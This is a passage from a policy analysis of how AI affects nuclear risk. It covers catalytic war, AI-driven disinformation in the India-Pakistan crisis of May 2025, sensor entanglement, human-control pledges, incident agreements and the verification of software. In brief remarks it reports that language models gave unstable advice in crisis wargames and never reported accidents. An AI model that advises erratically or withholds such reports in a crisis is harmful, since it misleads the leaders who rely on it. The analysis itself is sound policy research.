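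CSIS found that Russia reacts more forcefully when it believes the West was involved. In November 2024, after Ukraine fired Western missiles into Russia, Moscow launched a new nuclear-capable ballistic missile with a conventional warhead. After Spider's Web, Trump told Putin that Ukraine had not informed Washington in advance, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Trump warns Putin will seek revenge for Ukrainian drone strikes* (2025). If Putin had not believed him, the operation could have led to a confrontation between the United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers.

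### Catalytic war

A catalytic nuclear war is a war between two nuclear powers that a third party provokes. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts a reaction and comes out unchanged. During the Cold War, strategists feared that a small nuclear power would deliberately set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, but this never happened.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, Johnson (2021) argues that technology is making such a war more plausible. In the past, a third party would have needed a nuclear weapon, or something that looked like one, to start one. Now it might use AI to hack a warning system or spread large amounts of false information during a crisis. Johnson also argues that people facing too much information and unfamiliar technology tend to rely on quick, intuitive judgements.

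His opening example is from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then publicly called the story fictitious, which was enough to end the matter. The fake was crude and had reached a minister without the use of AI.

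For a third party to start a nuclear war this way, at least four things have to happen:

1. Its attack or forgery is convincing.
2. The victim blames the other nuclear power.
3. The victim's leaders act before they have checked.
4. Their action leads to nuclear use.

Suppose that in a severe crisis the chances are 20%, 30%, 10% and 5%. One attempt then has a 0.03% chance of causing nuclear war, or about 1 in 3,300. If AI makes forgeries three times as convincing, the chance rises to about 1 in 1,100. That is still small, but AI also makes attempts easier, and 100 independent attempts at those odds would together have about a 9% chance of causing nuclear war.

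The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the attempts are independent. Leaders who have seen 20 forgeries in a week will probably distrust the twenty-first, so each later attempt is less likely to succeed. They might also distrust a true warning, or a true denial from their rival.

Motive is another obstacle. Most states that could attack nuclear warning systems have a lot to lose. A government that starts a nuclear war between its neighbours risks fallout, economic ruin and discovery. Johnson concedes that attacking these systems is probably beyond less sophisticated groups today, though he expects AI to lower the barrier.

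Catalysis can also happen by accident, without such a motive. Ukraine wanted to stop bombers from attacking its cities, not to start a war between Russia and the United States. Wan points out that Russia still had to decide whether the West was involved and whether Ukraine had meant to weaken its nuclear forces. Starchak asks how a state would identify the organiser of such an attack if nobody claimed it. The phone call between Trump and Putin suggests that direct contact between leaders is a good safeguard, at least when they are willing to believe each other.

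### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The best recent test of how false information affects a nuclear crisis was the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. In April, gunmen had killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and on 7 May attacked what it called terrorist bases there. Over four days both countries used aircraft, missiles and large numbers of drones. On 10 May India struck several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, which is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

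Wan reports that AI-generated material spread false stories of captured territory and victories over strategic targets, and that mainstream media in India and Pakistan broadcast them. Some Indian channels announced an attack on Karachi's port that never happened. General Anil Chauhan, the head of India's armed forces, said afterwards that the military had spent about 15% of its time during the four-day conflict countering fake news.

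This diversion of the armed forces' effort is documented, but any effect on decisions to attack or escalate is not. Wan thinks the disinformation "could easily have spiralled into an extended conflict", perhaps a nuclear one, but cites no order that either government gave because of a fake. Commanders had radar, pilots' reports and their own intelligence, but television audiences did not, so the more likely danger was political. A public that believes its navy has destroyed an enemy port may see a ceasefire as a surrender, though in this case the governments still agreed to one.

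It is also unclear how much AI added. Television channels can broadcast rumours and old footage without it. AI makes convincing fakes faster and cheaper to produce, which matters most in the hours before anyone can check them.

Outside powers helped end the fighting, the reverse of what the theory of catalytic war predicts. The United States stepped in to broker the ceasefire, and China also claimed some credit. According to Foreign Affairs, fear of nuclear escalation draws in such mediators and shortens wars, though it does not prevent them.

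Small nuclear powers can exploit this through what the political scientist Vipin Narang calls a "catalytic" strategy, in which a weak state raises fears of nuclear use to make a stronger one intervene. On 10 May Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons. Asif, who was defence minister again, then denied that it had met. The announcement may have been a signal to Washington, but American diplomats were already making calls when it came.

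### From China to India to Pakistan

India arms against China as well as Pakistan. Its Agni-V missile can fly more than 5,000 kilometres, far more than it needs to reach any part of Pakistan. But Pakistan has to plan for all of India's weapons, including those meant for China. In 2017 Pakistan first tested Ababeel, a missile designed to carry several warheads, and said it would help its force survive growing missile defences in the region.

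AI could extend this chain from missiles to sensors. In 2024 India approved a plan for 52 surveillance satellites to watch its borders with both rivals. India could adapt software that finds Chinese launchers to find Pakistani ones. A system too weak to threaten China may be good enough to threaten Pakistan, because the distances are shorter. India's BrahMos cruise missile flies at nearly three times the speed of sound and covers 300 kilometres in about five minutes. A launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour would move only 2.5 kilometres in that time.

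Chinese forces clearly influence Indian planning, and Pakistan has named missile defence as a reason for new weapons, but there is little public evidence that Chinese AI has changed Indian nuclear forces or that Indian AI has changed Pakistan's. Pakistan would arm against India even if China did not exist, so China can explain only part of what Pakistan builds.

China also affects the rivalry directly. In July 2025 India's deputy army chief, Rahul Singh, said that China had given Pakistan live information about Indian deployments during the fighting. Pakistan's army chief rejected suggestions of outside help. If Singh was right, India faced both Pakistani missiles and Chinese sensors, and it may have a reason to jam Chinese satellites in the next war.

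### Why smaller nuclear powers may take more risks

North Korea and Pakistan have fewer warheads to lose than the great powers, and both face stronger conventional forces. A government that fears conventional defeat may threaten to use nuclear weapons early, while one that fears a strike on its leaders may be tempted to automate retaliation so that it can happen without them.

Pakistan mainly faces the first problem. It has refused to rule out using nuclear weapons first, and it developed Nasr, a short-range nuclear missile, to deter an invasion by Indian tanks. Wan quotes its aim of countering the "full-spectrum" of threats, which leaves India to guess what Pakistan would count as a threat. Short-range missiles have to be near the front, where Indian drones could find them. Pakistani commanders might therefore feel pressure to fire early or to give local officers more authority, even if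 Pakistan used no AI itself.

North Korea has both problems. Its September 2022 law on nuclear forces allows nuclear use if leaders judge an attack to be imminent. If an attack endangers the forces' command system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan made in advance. It also permits nuclear use against a non-nuclear state that attacks in "collusion" with a nuclear one, which clearly refers to South Korea or Japan.

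Officers with sealed orders, rather than a computer, could carry out the "automatic" launch in North Korea's law. Nobody has shown publicly that North Korea has a machine like the Soviet Perimeter system, and the law gives Kim Jong Un sole control over nuclear weapons. Kim might prefer automation to delegation because a computer cannot plot against him, but a ruler who fears a coup may dislike a computer that can fire without him almost as much as an officer who can.

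South Korea gives North Korea's leader reasons to worry. Its "Kill Chain" plan calls for conventional strikes on North Korean missiles before launch, and a companion plan targets the North's leadership in retaliation for an attack. Between 2023 and 2025 South Korea launched five military spy satellites, four of them with radar. Better image-recognition software would make both the satellites and the missiles they support more useful.

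The four premises fit this case unusually well. South Korea, a non-nuclear state, combines sensors in space with missiles on land and at sea, and threatens North Korea's small nuclear force. North Korea has noticed, and Wan describes its 2022 doctrine as a response to perceived aggression from South Korea and the United States. However, the law does not mention AI, and North Korea feared an attack on its leaders long before South Korea had its own spy satellites. AI could worsen the existing danger by making Kim believe he would have even less time to decide.

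### Allies inside the network

Allies share sensor data because each sees only part of the battlefield. In December 2023, the United States, Japan and South Korea began sharing missile-warning data in real time. That month, Australia, Britain and the United States also announced plans to use common AI algorithms on their P-8 patrol aircraft to process data from each other's sonar buoys. An Australian aircraft could then help an American one track a Chinese submarine, possibly a nuclear-armed one.

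Hosting early-warning equipment makes an ally more useful to its partner and more worth attacking. Australia hosts Pine Gap, a joint base that relays data from American early-warning satellites. In a war, China might want to disable the base to protect its conventional missiles, but doing so could also weaken American warning of a nuclear attack. Iran's 2026 attack on an American-made radar in Qatar shows that the risk to hosts is real.

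A hypothetical example shows why governments may agree to join a shared sensor network. If an ally can stop 70% of incoming missiles with its own sensors and 95% with shared ones, joining cuts the share that gets through from 30% to 5%. Fewer missiles then get through unless joining leads the enemy to fire more than six times as many. This calculation ignores cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, and a single nuclear warhead could outweigh everything else. An ally that expects a short conventional war should therefore be more willing to join than one that fears nuclear escalation.

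Partners also disagree about acceptable risks. Wan warns that when allies perceive a threat differently, their signals can become confused and their responses inconsistent. If the United States wants to blind a Chinese satellite and Japan does not, China may struggle to tell whose view will prevail. Shared software makes such disagreements more serious, because a Japanese radar might supply the data for an American strike that Japan's government would have refused to carry out itself.

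Australia has favoured integration, with safeguards. Its governments say that activities at joint bases take place with Australia's "full knowledge and concurrence", though faster targeting would leave less time to obtain it. Japan has tried to combine integration with autonomy. It created a joint operations command in 2025 to work more closely with American forces, but insists that the two militaries keep separate chains of command. It is also buying American Tomahawk missiles, which need good targeting data to be much use at long range. Japan's separate chain of command protects its right to refuse, but Japan has less real independence if most of the data come from the United States.

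France shows that an ally can have more autonomy. It has its own nuclear weapons and military satellites and stays outside NATO's nuclear planning group, but few countries could afford to do the same. Some allies are discussing a nuclear deterrent of their own. Foreign Affairs cites Poland's president, several German politicians and growing public support in South Korea, but argues that nuclear weapons have not protected Russia's bombers or Israel's cities. That is a fair answer to allies who fear drones and missiles, but it is less convincing to a country that fears invasion by a nuclear power and doubts that Washington would fight for it.

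## Agreements and design choices that could limit the danger

A government can reduce some of these dangers on its own, for instance by no longer using the same satellite both to warn of nuclear attack and to support its missile defences. Other dangers depend on what a rival does, so reducing them requires an agreement. So far, governments have found it easiest to make promises that require them to give up the least.

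### What a state can do alone

Separating nuclear from conventional networks makes it less likely that an attacker will damage nuclear systems while fighting a conventional war. One partial method is a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data flow in only one direction. A warning satellite could send data through it to the missile defences, but an intruder in the missile-defence network could not use that connection to reach the satellite's controls. An enemy would still have a reason to attack the satellite, because disabling it would weaken the missile defences. Removing that reason requires separate satellites for nuclear and conventional missions, which is expensive, and rivals have to believe that the nuclear satellites have no other use.

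Independent warning channels guard against errors that spread through shared software. The simplest is a screen that shows an officer radar data that no AI model has processed. It is cheap, but it helps only if the officer has a few minutes to look at it.

Requiring several people to authorise a launch protects against one person's mistake, but it can block a genuine order. Suppose each officer wrongly approves one false alarm in 100 and answers the telephone 90% of the time.

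| Rule | Chance of approving a false alarm if everyone answers | Chance that enough officers answer |
|---|---|---|
| One officer decides | 1 in 100 | 90% |
| All three must agree | 1 in 1 million | 73% |
| Any two of three must agree | about 3 in 10,000 | 97% |

The two-of-three rule is safer and more reliable than leaving the decision to a single officer, but only if the officers judge independently. Three people who read the same AI summary may all make the same mistake. In the United States, the two-person rule applies to those who handle weapons and carry out launch orders, but the president alone can decide to use them. The rule can therefore stop a rogue crew, but it doesn't prevent a misinformed president from ordering a launch.

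Testing a system under simulated attack can reveal weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. Testers might hack a warning network, jam its radars and feed it decoys at the same time. If a warning model handles 300 simulated attacks without a failure, they can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, but only against attacks like the ones they simulated. Such tests could form part of a "fail-safe" review, in which a state checks its own nuclear systems for ways they could fail. A 2026 paper by Syed Ali Zia Jaffery, listed in the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, calls these reviews a confidence-building measure, meaning a step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Announcing a review may mildly reassure a rival, but the rival will not see the results.

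A state can also choose where to use AI. Jill Hruby, a former director of an American nuclear weapons laboratory, thinks AI is relatively low-risk and probably stabilising when it supports decisions or makes communications more reliable, though she wants more technical research first. Language models gave unstable advice in crisis games, which suggests that her view of decision support is too optimistic.

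Ending plans for a quick counterattack would do more to reduce the danger from false alarms than any other step a country could take alone. Daryl Kimball recommends this in Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). But a government that fears losing its missiles on the ground is the least likely to do it, and China is moving in the opposite direction.

### What governments have promised

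On 16 November 2024 in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University had prepared the way. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, by Sisson and other American and Chinese participants, dates the start of these talks to October 2019. According to Brookings (2025), the two teams soon found that they lacked shared definitions, so they wrote a glossary of AI terms. They also found that both sides wanted humans to control nuclear launches. Experts outside government can therefore prepare an official promise, though this one took five years. The promise is a political statement that does not define "human control" and provides no way to check compliance.

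Britain and France have a broader policy of human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" extends the policy to warnings and advice. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review used similar language.

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, that demanded human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. According to the United Nations, 118 states voted for the resolution, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Mennesson and Harjani note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026) that no nuclear-weapon state supported it. The resolution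 is not legally binding, even though it uses the word "demands".

The United States has become more hostile to UN action on military AI in general. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that it supported a broad resolution in 2024 but opposed a similar one a year later because it feared "a global governance regime". It also skipped the first UN meeting on military AI, held in Geneva in June 2026, where Russia rejected any binding measures, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (95.5 WSB, 2026).

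The American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which began outside the UN, calls on states to "implement appropriate safeguards to mitigate risks of failures in military AI capabilities". It is not legally binding. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The first version, from February 2023, promised human control over nuclear use, but the United States removed that promise before the final version came out in November 2023.

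The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023, where the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 states backed a "Blueprint for Action" that mentioned human control of nuclear weapons, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and the United States and China were not among them.

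The newest promise covers conventional war as well. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a broader version from the same interview, in which humans would be involved in "any military decisions". The difference is large because a single operation can include thousands of decisions about targets. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

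| Text | Nuclear launch decision | Nuclear warning and advice | Conventional targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| British and French policy | Yes | Yes, if critical to the decision | No |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Yes | Yes, within NC3 | No |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Not specifically | General safeguards | General safeguards |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, in Bessent's narrower version | Probably | No | Only the decision to launch a major operation |

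### How a state can keep its promise and still blunder

Even if a president intends to keep the promise of human control and makes the decision personally, software can shape everything the president knows. For example, one AI model might classify a flare of heat as a missile launch, a second might combine that detection with a faint radar echo, and a third might offer three possible responses, from which the president picks one in four minutes.

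A crisis can also start outside nuclear command. If targeting software ranks a warning satellite used by both nuclear and conventional forces as the top target, an officer can approve the attack without anyone deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. The Biden-Xi statement on human control of that decision would apply only later, when the satellite's alarmed owner considers how to respond.

The American military already combines human launch authority with wide use of AI. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission. This is compatible with the promise of human launch authority, since the command uses AI to analyse data. A former White House official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* calls keeping AI out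 of nuclear command altogether "profoundly wrong", because AI could greatly improve early warning. In mid-2021, the same official had suggested ruling out AI for nuclear decisions, and Pentagon staff wondered why anyone would want to use it for that.

SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) therefore recommends that states define human oversight for each nuclear-related function. For a warning system, this might mean that officers can always see the raw data, and for a targeting system, that a nuclear specialist reviews every attack on a satellite.

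Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. One possible design is targeting software that cannot propose any target on a protected list. This would work even when planning is too fast for specialists to object. However, the list depends on planners knowing which enemy systems have nuclear roles, and rivals keep much of that secret.

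### Rules for encounters between uncrewed forces

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships and aircraft harassed each other at sea, and some collided. The two governments responded with the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required ships to keep clear of each other and banned simulated attacks, such as aiming guns at a passing ship. Naval officers met every year to discuss complaints. The agreement did not limit the number or type of ships, so neither side had to give up any forces.

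Uncrewed vehicles have exposed a gap in these rules. Before the American drone crashed into the Black Sea in March 2023, Russian pilots dumped fuel and flew in front of it. CNAS's *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) concludes that this would have broken the agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues for an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, which would give states a procedure to follow after an accident involving an autonomous system. The agreement might set minimum distances, require uncrewed vessels to identify themselves by radio, and give their owners an hour to report a malfunction. According to CNAS (2024), starting with two countries has advantages, because only one other government has to agree and others may join later.

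Such rules would interrupt the step from accident to retaliation by requiring the kind of report that no model made in Payne's crisis games. But a report helps only if the other side believes it. Suppose a state thinks there is a 50% chance that an attack on its ship was an accident. If honest owners report 90% of real accidents and attackers falsely claim an accident 30% of the time, hearing the claim should raise the state's estimate to 75%. If owners also had to hand over data logs that are hard to fake, and false claims fell to 5%, the estimate would rise to about 95%.

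The 1972 rules also worked because captains could understand them and admirals could punish those who broke them. For drones, engineers would have to translate "keep clear" into software that recognises every relevant situation. Governments may also take more risks with drones because losing one kills no crew. Some clashes are too fast for any procedure to be followed. CNAS (2022) observed that shipboard defence systems, unlike nuclear command, do not require a human decision.

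### Hotlines and advance notice

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House described the channel as being for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The channel's military value depends on what counts as an incident, since officials might use it to discuss a hacked hospital but not a drone that fired without orders.

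A hotline also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even if both sides are willing to talk, there may not be time for a call when a country plans to launch its nuclear missiles on warning of an attack. A hotline is more useful earlier, when a satellite has failed and its owner is deciding whether to send missiles out of their bases.

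Advance notice can prevent some misunderstandings. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* suggests adapting the Vienna Document, under which European and other states exchange military information and announce large exercises. An AI version could begin with voluntary notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems. A government is less likely to mistake a rival's 500 uncrewed boats for an invasion if it was told about the exercise beforehand. But a government can also announce an exercise to hide preparations for an attack. In February 2022, Russia said its troops in Belarus were there for an exercise, and some of them then invaded Ukraine.

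### Keeping nuclear command off the target list

A mutual promise not to attack NC3 would address entanglement most directly. India and Pakistan set a partial precedent in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They exchange lists of these sites every January, including in 2026, months after their four-day conflict. The agreement covers sites such as reactors, which are easy to identify and have little military value in a conventional war. A warning satellite that helps shoot down conventional missiles is a more tempting target. Each country would also have to reveal which satellites its NC3 depends on, and might list all its satellites to protect its conventional forces. A limit of, say, ten satellites per country would force it to choose which ones to list.

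A promise not to attack shared satellites may help much less than expected unless governments nearly always keep it. In the earlier example, the attacker disabled the shared satellite in 10% of purely conventional wars. Suppose the promise cuts that to 2%. For every 1,000 wars, the number of these conventional attacks falls from 99 to about 20, but each one is more alarming, because the victim's estimate of the chance that a nuclear strike is coming rises from 8% to 31%. If the chance that the victim overreacts rises in proportion, the expected number of overreactions falls by only about a quarter. If the promise instead cuts the 10% to 0.1%, the expected number of overreactions falls by almost 90%.

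Joint study could narrow the gap between what an attacker intends and what the victim fears. SIPRI suggests that nuclear-armed states jointly identify which attributes of AI systems they find destabilising. They could do the same for attacks across domains. American and Chinese officers could separately rank 20 events by how destabilising they find them, such as the jamming of a warning satellite or an intrusion into a port's computers, and then compare their lists. If one side ranked the jamming third and the other fifteenth, both would have learned with little effort that they view its danger differently. However, each side has a reason to exaggerate its sensitivity to deter attacks, and Chinese participants may not know their own government's nuclear strategy.

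The unofficial channel for such work is still active. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, written by an American and a Chinese author, discusses steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security.

### Why software is hard to verify

Verification means checking that the other side is keeping an agreement. Arms control inspectors have usually checked objects that are large, scarce and slow to build, such as missile silos. Software is harder to check because an engineer can copy a model in minutes, change what it detects with an update, and store it on a pocket-sized drive.

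Suppose an agreement bans software that recognises missile launchers, and five of a state's 100 drones carry it. An inspector who examines ten drones at random has about a 42% chance of finding at least one that does. But if the state can install the software after the inspector leaves, passing the inspection is very weak evidence of compliance.

An inspector who examined a targeting model closely enough to know what it can do would also learn how to fool it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is a general obstacle to arms control, because the openness needed to verify an agreement can also expose a state to attack.

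States could instead limit what others can see:

- Warheads. If each mobile launcher takes 45 warheads to destroy, as in the earlier example, an attacker limited to 1,550 could destroy at most 34 launchers, however good its software was.
- Distances. If two states agreed to keep their spacecraft 100 kilometres from each other's warning satellites, a spacecraft approaching at 10 metres a second would take almost three hours to reach one. Telescopes and radars on the ground could detect the violation.
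- Places. Attack submarines and underwater drones could stay out of agreed areas where a rival keeps its missile submarines. Checking this would be harder, since a navy that complied would look much like one that was hiding well.

These limits reduce what the software can accomplish without changing the software itself. They also restrict forces that states want for other purposes, so governments will find them harder to accept than a promise about launch decisions.

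In principle, hardware could provide direct evidence of what software a drone is running. A tamper-resistant chip inside the drone would calculate a fingerprint of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters it. The chip would sign the fingerprint cryptographically and send it to the inspector, a process called remote attestation. For this to work, both sides would have to trust the chip's design and manufacture, agree in advance on which program the drone may run, and use signatures that neither can forge. The fingerprint would also have to cover the AI model and its list of targets, as well as the program that uses them. Even then, the chip could show only that this drone was running the approved software. Inspectors would still have to find every drone and computer without such a chip.

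Simpler hardware is more promising inside a state's own forces. A command post could have a physical switch that blocks launch orders until a person turns it, regardless of what the software does. A rival cannot easily confirm that the switch exists, but the state that installed it still benefits.

### Arms control after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, although inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. It had also banned each side from interfering with the satellites and other sensors the other used to check compliance, so its expiry ended a legal protection for some satellites as well as a limit on weapons.

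Perry World House names Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's build-up as key obstacles to extending the treaty. A successor would be harder to negotiate because it might have to include China, and an American force large enough to match Russia and China combined would look threatening to each of them.

The wider framework is also in trouble. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most states have given up the right to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers have promised to pursue disarmament. The NPT review conference that ended in May 2026 was the third in a row to finish without an agreed document, even though the chair had cut the draft to the treaty's most basic principles.

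Perry World House nevertheless considers AI one of the more promising areas for cooperation, because concern about it has created political momentum that older arms control lacks. Its 2026 project seeks measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept. Perry World House acknowledges that AI changes quickly but argues that armed forces adopt it slowly, so an agreement reached now would remain relevant for years. This argument is convincing for nuclear command, parts of which still ran on floppy disks in 2016, but less convincing for conventional targeting, where the number of Maven users doubled in about nine months.

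The American and Chinese agreements of late 2026 support the project's optimism, but Russia was not part of them. UN talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026 ended with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that American and Russian opposition left it unclear whether those rules would be binding.

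### The case against limits

Critics argue that limits may bind only the states that comply. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Software would be even easier to hide. Distrust between the United States and China is already high. According to the 2022 CNAS article, retired Chinese military leaders said they saw the Pentagon's AI principles as a bad-faith way to avoid negotiations on autonomous weapons.

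Limits could also prevent defensive improvements. A ban on AI throughout nuclear command would rule out software that helps officers recognise a false alarm or detect an intruder. Read literally, it would even prohibit the rule-based programs that already identify missile launches for American operators.

Another objection is that some promises are unnecessary. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that using nuclear weapons will always be a political and military decision, so leaders will not hand it to a machine. A provision of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 already calls for a human in the loop. If leaders would keep control anyway, they give up nothing by promising to do so, which helps explain why Biden and Xi could agree on it. But the Soviet Perimeter system and North Korea's law on automatic retaliation suggest that not every leader can be relied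 on to keep control.

Fear of cheating is a weak argument against safeguards that states can adopt alone. A separate radar display, for example, protects its owner from a false alarm even if every rival cheats. The argument is also weak against rules for incidents, because the victim of a violation usually sees it and can stop complying too. It is much stronger against a ban on software that finds launchers, because a state that secretly kept such software could gain a great deal and inspectors would be unlikely to find it.
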